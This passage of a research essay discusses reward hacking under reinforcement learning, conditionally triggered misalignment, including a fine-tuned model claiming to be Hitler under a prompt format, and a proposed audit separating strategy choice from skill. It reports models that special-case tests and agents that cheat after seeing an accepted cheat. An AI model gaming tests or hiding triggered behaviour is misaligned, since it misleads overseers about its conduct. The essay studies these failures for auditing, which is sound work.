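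A simpler explanation is that the instruction reduces how much the model learns. If a model already hacks on nearly every attempt when the prompt asks for it, the rewards in each group are almost equal and RLVR has little left to change. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions generally worked better if they produced more of the unwanted behavior before training. If the model simply learned less, bringing the instruction back after training should have no more effect than it had before, whereas it should have a stronger effect if the preference depends on the instruction.

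### Which condition the model learns

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found several cases in which the behavior returned. In one, they trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions in a distinctive format, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked its name in that format, the trained model claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time. In another version, every training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of these models claimed to be Hitler nearly every time with that instruction and almost never without it, so the preference was present but depended on the prompt.

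The condition also matched instructions with a different meaning. When the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters, the behavior returned at substantial rates, though the rates varied widely between training runs. In a separate experiment with insecure code, models trained under an instruction to be malicious later gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained with secure code. In both experiments, the models seem to have linked the behavior partly to the form of the prompt.

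This makes ordinary tests less reassuring. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to general questions such as one about being bored on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. A tester who never mentioned fish or the sea would have missed the problem.

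These experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts, including their reasoning, and that difference may matter. When GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions by imitating its own false answers, prompts similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer caused misalignment. The exact instruction still did, in about 12 percent of answers, compared with 22 percent when the false answers came from another model. Qwen3-32B did not improve similarly when trained on its own answers. It is therefore uncertain how narrow a condition RLVR would produce.

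Jose and Stastny also tried to change a model's view of hacking before it learned to hack. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as compatible with aligned behavior. The model then described hacking favorably, even when challenged in a debate, and approved of its own hacks. But after reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores across training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. An explicit instruction during reinforcement learning still reduced misalignment in the models trained on the documents, although one version of the instruction was unreliable.

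Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override a link between hacking and misconduct that the model had learned from its original training text. In a second experiment, documents linked hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which the model did not previously associate with hacking. After learning to hack, the model gave more answers that reflected this preference. In the first experiment, the model's stated approval of hacking poorly predicted its behavior after it learned to hack, though the experiments used only one model and one training environment.

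## Testing strategy choice and skill separately: an audit worked through

In Jose and Stastny's experiments, a model's stated approval of hacking poorly predicted its behavior after training. An auditor who wants to know which strategies a model prefers therefore has to observe its choices. An accuracy score doesn't reveal those choices, because it depends on both which strategy the model chooses and how well it carries that strategy out.

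Psychologists can measure strategy choice and skill separately in people. Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, introduced the choice/no-choice method with 20- and 70-year-olds who multiplied large numbers. In the choice condition, people could use mental calculation, pencil and paper, or a calculator. In the no-choice conditions, they had to use one of these for every problem, so the researchers could measure how fast and accurate they were with each. Differences in speed and accuracy between the strategies best predicted how often people chose each one on a given problem. Both age groups did better when they had a choice.

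When people choose their own strategies, their performance is a biased measure of skill, because they tend to use each strategy where it works well. In *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection*, 18 people estimated answers by rounding numbers down or up. They rounded down on 75 percent of problems with small units digits and 29 percent of those with large ones. Their error rates were 3 to 4 percent when the strategy suited the problem and 9 to 13 percent when it didn't. Asking people which strategy they used creates a different bias. According to *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, they may over-report noticeable strategies and under-report fast, automatic ones. A model's written reasoning can also leave out a strategy it used, as Google found when it accidentally penalized mentions of shortcuts.

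### Five steps

An audit of a language model could use the same design:

1. List the strategies the model can use on a set of problems.
2. Impose each strategy on every problem and record how often it succeeds.
3. Give the model the same problems without specifying a strategy, and record how often it chooses each one.
4. Change details that have no bearing on which strategy works, such as the opening word or the order of the facts, and repeat step 3.
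5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on other checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, carried out versions of the first three steps on puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. They listed four strategies, including supposition following (assume something and trace its consequences) and chain construction (link one implication to the next). They then labeled 100 answers per prompt by hand. These are the results for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters:

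| Strategy | Used when free to choose | Used when told to | Accuracy when told to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposition following | 88% | 99% | 45.1% |
| Chain construction | 12% | 61% | 49.0% |
| Compound | 12% | 81% | 47.1% |
| Concatenation | 17% | 55% | 47.4% |

The free choices add up to more than 100 percent because one answer can use several strategies. Phi-4 was 47.2 percent accurate when it chose freely, so choosing gave it no advantage over following an instruction. The strategies may not be equally good, even though their scores are similar. When told to use chain construction, the model didn't do so in 39 percent of its answers, so the 49.0 percent score measures the effect of the instruction more than the success of the strategy. Discarding those answers would bring back the original bias if the model followed the instruction mainly on puzzles that suited chain construction.

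At least one of the four instructions led to a right answer on 82.9 percent of the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that better choices could greatly improve accuracy, but four attempts with the same instruction would also solve more puzzles than one attempt would. If every attempt had an independent 47 percent chance of success, four attempts would solve 92 percent. To measure what better choices could add, an auditor has to sample each strategy several times on each puzzle and compare the success rates.

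Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did repeat their samples in *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*. They collected human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems, matched the strategies in them to 30 templates, and gave two models one strategy at a time as guidance. Strategies that appeared often in the solutions did not necessarily help most. Guidance to use similar triangles or prime factorization worked better when it came from human solutions, while guidance to divide a problem into cases often worked better when it came from model solutions. They estimated each success rate as (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), so three successes in four attempts give 67 percent instead of 75. This keeps a few lucky attempts from counting too much. Their measure counts any right answer, whether or not the model followed the guidance, so it also measures the value of a hint more than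 skill at a strategy.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Step 2 tests the model's ability to use a strategy, and step 3 separately tests its tendency to use that strategy unprompted. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried." Imposing a strategy is a practical way to make a model try it. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice requires AI developers to examine both capabilities and tendencies, such as a tendency to hallucinate.

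More ability never hurts, but both too much and too little of a tendency can. A model that never checks its work misses errors, and one that checks constantly may run out of space before it answers. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent this with two limits:

chance of success = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and a sets how sharply success falls outside that range. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so a model does worse if it is too cautious or too reckless. Removing the upper limit turns the formula into a standard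 model of ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made the questions easy so that ability wouldn't limit the results. The tendencies they estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on others, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either did alone. A strategy audit can't always use easy problems, because some strategies matter only on hard ones, so it has to measure each strategy's success and account for it.

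### An audit of one choice

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, came closest to the complete audit. They trained two models to answer questions about images, with a tool for enlarging part of the image. The strategy choice was whether to call the tool or answer directly. They then tested 21 checkpoints of each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool.

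For questions that a model gets wrong without the tool, they calculated the benefit of calling it as

share of questions failed without the tool × share of those with a tool call × share of those calls that lead to a right answer

If a model fails 40 percent of questions without the tool, calls it on half of those and gets 30 percent of that half right, the benefit is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. The second factor measures choice and the third measures skill. A similar product gives the harm from calling the tool on questions the model would have answered correctly without it.

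Improvement without the tool accounted for at least 70 percent of the change that Ma and colleagues measured in both models. Training also made the tool less harmful, but did little to help the models use it on questions they still couldn't answer without it. The questions a model still fails late in training are harder than those it failed at the start, so the researchers had to account for this change in the set of questions. Success after calling the tool rose substantially on the questions each model had failed at the start, but rose little on those it still failed without the tool.

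They also examined one model's remaining failures on three benchmarks, which show problems with both choice and skill. The model had called the tool in 99 cases and had not called it in 271. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 cases without a call and judged that the model should have made one in 82. When it called the tool, it enlarged the wrong area 52 times, and 37 times it enlarged the right area but still gave a wrong answer.

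Other studies have carried out parts of the audit on language models:

| Step | Published versions | Proposed additions |
|---|---|---|
| List strategies | Templates (Liang and colleagues), categories found in activations (Venhoff and colleagues) | Repeat the audit with broader and narrower lists |
| Impose each one | Instructions (Zhang and colleagues), separately trained models (Krishnamurthy and colleagues), partial answers (Chen and colleagues) | Impose each strategy in several ways and compare the results |
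| Measure free choices | Labels from people (Zhang and colleagues) or another model (Hu and colleagues) | Correct the shares for labeling errors |
| Vary irrelevant cues | First words and the order of equations (Nguyen and colleagues) | Use the same problems as in the other steps |
| Compare checkpoints | 21 checkpoints (Ma and colleagues), before and after RLVR (Chen and colleagues) | Track how sensitivity to cues changes during training |

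None of these studies carries out all five steps on one model and one set of problems, so the complete audit is still a proposal.

### Dividing a gain between choice and skill

Once an auditor has each strategy's share and success rate at two checkpoints, a formula from demography can divide the change in accuracy. One population may have a higher death rate than another because it is older, or because people of the same age are more likely to die. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for separating these causes, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, explain. With strategies in place of age groups, it becomes

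choice = Σ [π₁(r) − π₀(r)] · [p₀(r) + p₁(r)]/2

skill = Σ [π₀(r) + π₁(r)]/2 · [p₁(r) − p₀(r)]

where π(r) is the share of strategy r, p(r) is its success rate, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later checkpoints. The choice term values each change in share at the strategy's average success rate. The skill term weights each change in success by the strategy's average share. The two terms add up exactly to the change in accuracy.

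As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has two strategies:

| | Share before | Share after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Strategy B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Accuracy before training is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 38 percent. Afterward it is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 70.5 percent, a gain of 32.5 points. The split is

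choice = 0.7 × 0.725 − 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.2975

skill = 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.0275

Better choices therefore account for 29.75 points and better skill for 2.75.

The midpoint averages are a convention. The change in shares accounts for 28 points at the original success rates, and the change in skill accounts for 1 point at the original shares. The other 3.5 points arise because the model both used strategy A more often and got better at it. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that reports this interaction separately, while the midpoint version divides it equally between shares and skill.

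The interaction is small in this example, but it can decide which cause looks larger. Take the model that knew both forward and backward reasoning, and assume that it chose evenly before RLVR and correctly afterward. With the success rates of the models that knew only one strategy, the formula gives these estimates, in percentage points:

| How the estimate treats the interaction | Choice | Skill |
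|---|---|---|
| All of it goes to skill | 28 | 30 |
| Half goes to each (midpoint averages) | 36 | 22 |
| All of it goes to choice | 43 | 15 |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues considered selection the larger cause. The midpoint split supports this, but the conclusion depends on how the 15 points that required both changes are divided between selection and skill. An auditor should report the interaction whenever it is this large.

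### What accuracy can hide

Before RLVR, all three versions of that model scored about 80 percent on problems of two to five steps. The two versions with one strategy were nearly perfect on the type of problem that suited it and much weaker on the other type. The version with both strategies often chose the wrong one. RLVR on longer problems then brought the single-strategy versions to 50.8 and 58.3 percent on those problems, and the version with both strategies to 95.7 percent. Measuring the versions' choices before training would have shown that only the one with both strategies could improve by choosing better.

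An audit could also find a harmful strategy that a model can use but rarely chooses. Suppose a model special-cases the tests in one of every 1,000 programming attempts. This changes its accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and a test of 500 ordinary attempts has a 61 percent chance of missing it. If the auditor tells the model to special-case the tests, a few dozen attempts are enough to measure how well it can do so. These instructed attempts don't show when the model would choose the strategy unprompted, so the audit also varies the context. Vaid's agents, for example, rarely cheated until they saw a cheat that had been accepted.

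If two strategies succeed equally often, a certain word in the context can also switch a model from one to the other without changing its score. The switch still matters if one strategy is unsafe or hard to monitor. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) measured how often four models inspected safety evidence before acting. Each model's rate varied by 10 to 16 points across five settings, including healthcare and content moderation, even though the study balanced the severity, cost and probability of harm across them. The models justified nearly all their choices with expected-value calculations, whether they inspected the evidence or skipped it, so the type of reason they gave wouldn't have revealed the difference.

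Training may also remove useful strategies while accuracy rises. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that RLVR favors correct strategies that apply widely, such as brute computation, over correct ones that are difficult and specialized. If specialized problems are rare in the test, losing those strategies will barely affect the average score. Step 3 would show that the model had stopped choosing the specialized strategy, and step 2 would show whether it could still use it.

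### Imposed strategies may differ from chosen ones

An instruction can affect both which strategy a model uses and how well it performs. Ma and colleagues compared two ways of making their models answer without the tool. Describing the tool but blocking its use led to lower accuracy than not mentioning it, by 5.8 points for one model and 13.0 points for the other. An auditor who relied on the first method would have underestimated the models' skill without the tool.

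The auditor could impose each strategy in several ways, such as with an instruction, an opening sentence or a steering vector. If the success rates agree, they are less likely to be side effects of how the strategy was imposed. The auditor could also compare the model's activations when it chooses a strategy with its activations when it has to use that strategy. A large difference would be a warning that the model's skill may differ between the two cases, although similar activations wouldn't guarantee equal skill.

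The auditor can also test whether the shares and the imposed success rates together predict accuracy under free choice. For the model with forward and backward reasoning, they predict 39.7 percent before RLVR, assuming it chose evenly between the two, but it scored 47.0 percent. Its choices may have been somewhat better than random, or it may have carried out the strategies better than the models trained on only one.

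A gap can also appear because a model uses strategies where they work best. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Strategy A solves 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones, and strategy B solves 50 percent of each. A model that uses A on every easy problem and B on every hard one gets 70 percent right. But it uses each strategy half the time, and the imposed success rates across all problems are 60 percent for A and 50 percent for B, so the predicted accuracy is only 55 percent. The missing 15 points come from matching strategies to problems. To count them as part of choice, the auditor has to calculate the split for each problem, or each type of problem, and then average the results. This takes many samples, since the auditor has to estimate each strategy's success rate on each problem.

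### Unreliable labels

Labeling mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose the labels in the two-strategy illustration are right 86 percent of the time, as in Hu and colleagues' study, with mistakes equally likely in both directions. Strategy A's share then appears to rise from 28 to 79 percent instead of from 20 to 90. If the auditor also calculates success rates from the labeled answers, the formula gives 10.1 points to choice and 22.4 to skill, although the true figures are 29.75 and 2.75. Skill looks more important because, after training, more than half of the answers labeled B actually used A.

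Using the success rates from step 2 reduces this problem, since the auditor already knows which strategy each attempt was supposed to use. With the same faulty shares but correct success rates, the two terms add up to only 24.1 of the 32.5 points, so the auditor can tell that something is wrong. If the auditor checks a sample by hand to find the labeler's error rate, they can also correct the shares. Here, subtracting 0.14 from each observed share and dividing the result by 0.72 recovers the true values.

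If three labelers are each right 86 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right about 95 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help when all three misread the same answers. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of audits run by language models, averaged the scores of three judge models after its first judge refused too often. It found that audit results can depend on what information the auditing model receives, so repeating the judgments doesn't remove every source of error.

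Agreement also depends on how fine the distinctions are. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, had one model write 8,376 questions about 28 tendencies. Each question had an intended range on a seven-level scale. A second model rated the questions without seeing those ranges. Its range matched the intended one exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions, and both ends were within one level for 83.2 percent. Labels like these could support a comparison of broad groups, but not one that depends on differences of a single level.

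Categories found in activations provide a second set of labels that doesn't rely on a judge's reading of each sentence. Venhoff and colleagues compared one model's categories with descriptions written by people, and 14 of the 15 matched. This supports the category names, but an auditor would still have to check individual sentences. If the two sets of labels differ for an answer, the auditor can examine it by hand.

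### Skill at one level can be choice at another

The hardest objection to answer is that the split depends on how finely the auditor divides strategies. Suppose strategy A in the illustration has a careful version that always succeeds 90 percent of the time and a careless version that always succeeds 50 percent of the time. Before training, the model uses them equally, so A succeeds 70 percent of the time. Afterward it uses the careful version in 62.5 percent of its attempts with A, and A succeeds 75 percent of the time. The same 32.5-point gain then has three correct descriptions:

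| Strategies counted | Choice | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| One (A and B together) | 0 | 32.5 |
| Two (A and B) | 29.75 | 2.75 |
| Three (careful A, careless A and B) | 32.5 | 0 |

An auditor can't choose among the three descriptions by labeling more accurately, because all three fit the data perfectly. Internal measurements don't resolve the choice either, because a researcher decides how many categories to look for. Venhoff and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 categories. Their quality scores kept rising with the number of categories, but the improvement slowed at around 10 to 20. That gives an auditor a reasonable range to try, but not a correct number.

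The auditor can report the split between choice and skill at several levels of detail, stating which strategies count as distinct at each level. A large contribution from choice is more informative when the model chooses among a few broad strategies than when it chooses among hundreds of narrow moves.

The auditor can test this distinction by imposing the finer strategies. Suppose the auditor tells the earlier checkpoint to use the careful version of A. If it succeeds 90 percent of the time, it already had that skill, and training changed how often the model used it. If it succeeds only 75 percent of the time and the later checkpoint succeeds 90 percent of the time, training improved how well the model carries out the careful version. If the auditor can't find a way to make the model use one version instead of the other, there is little practical reason to count them as separate strategies,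 and the improvement is better described as skill.
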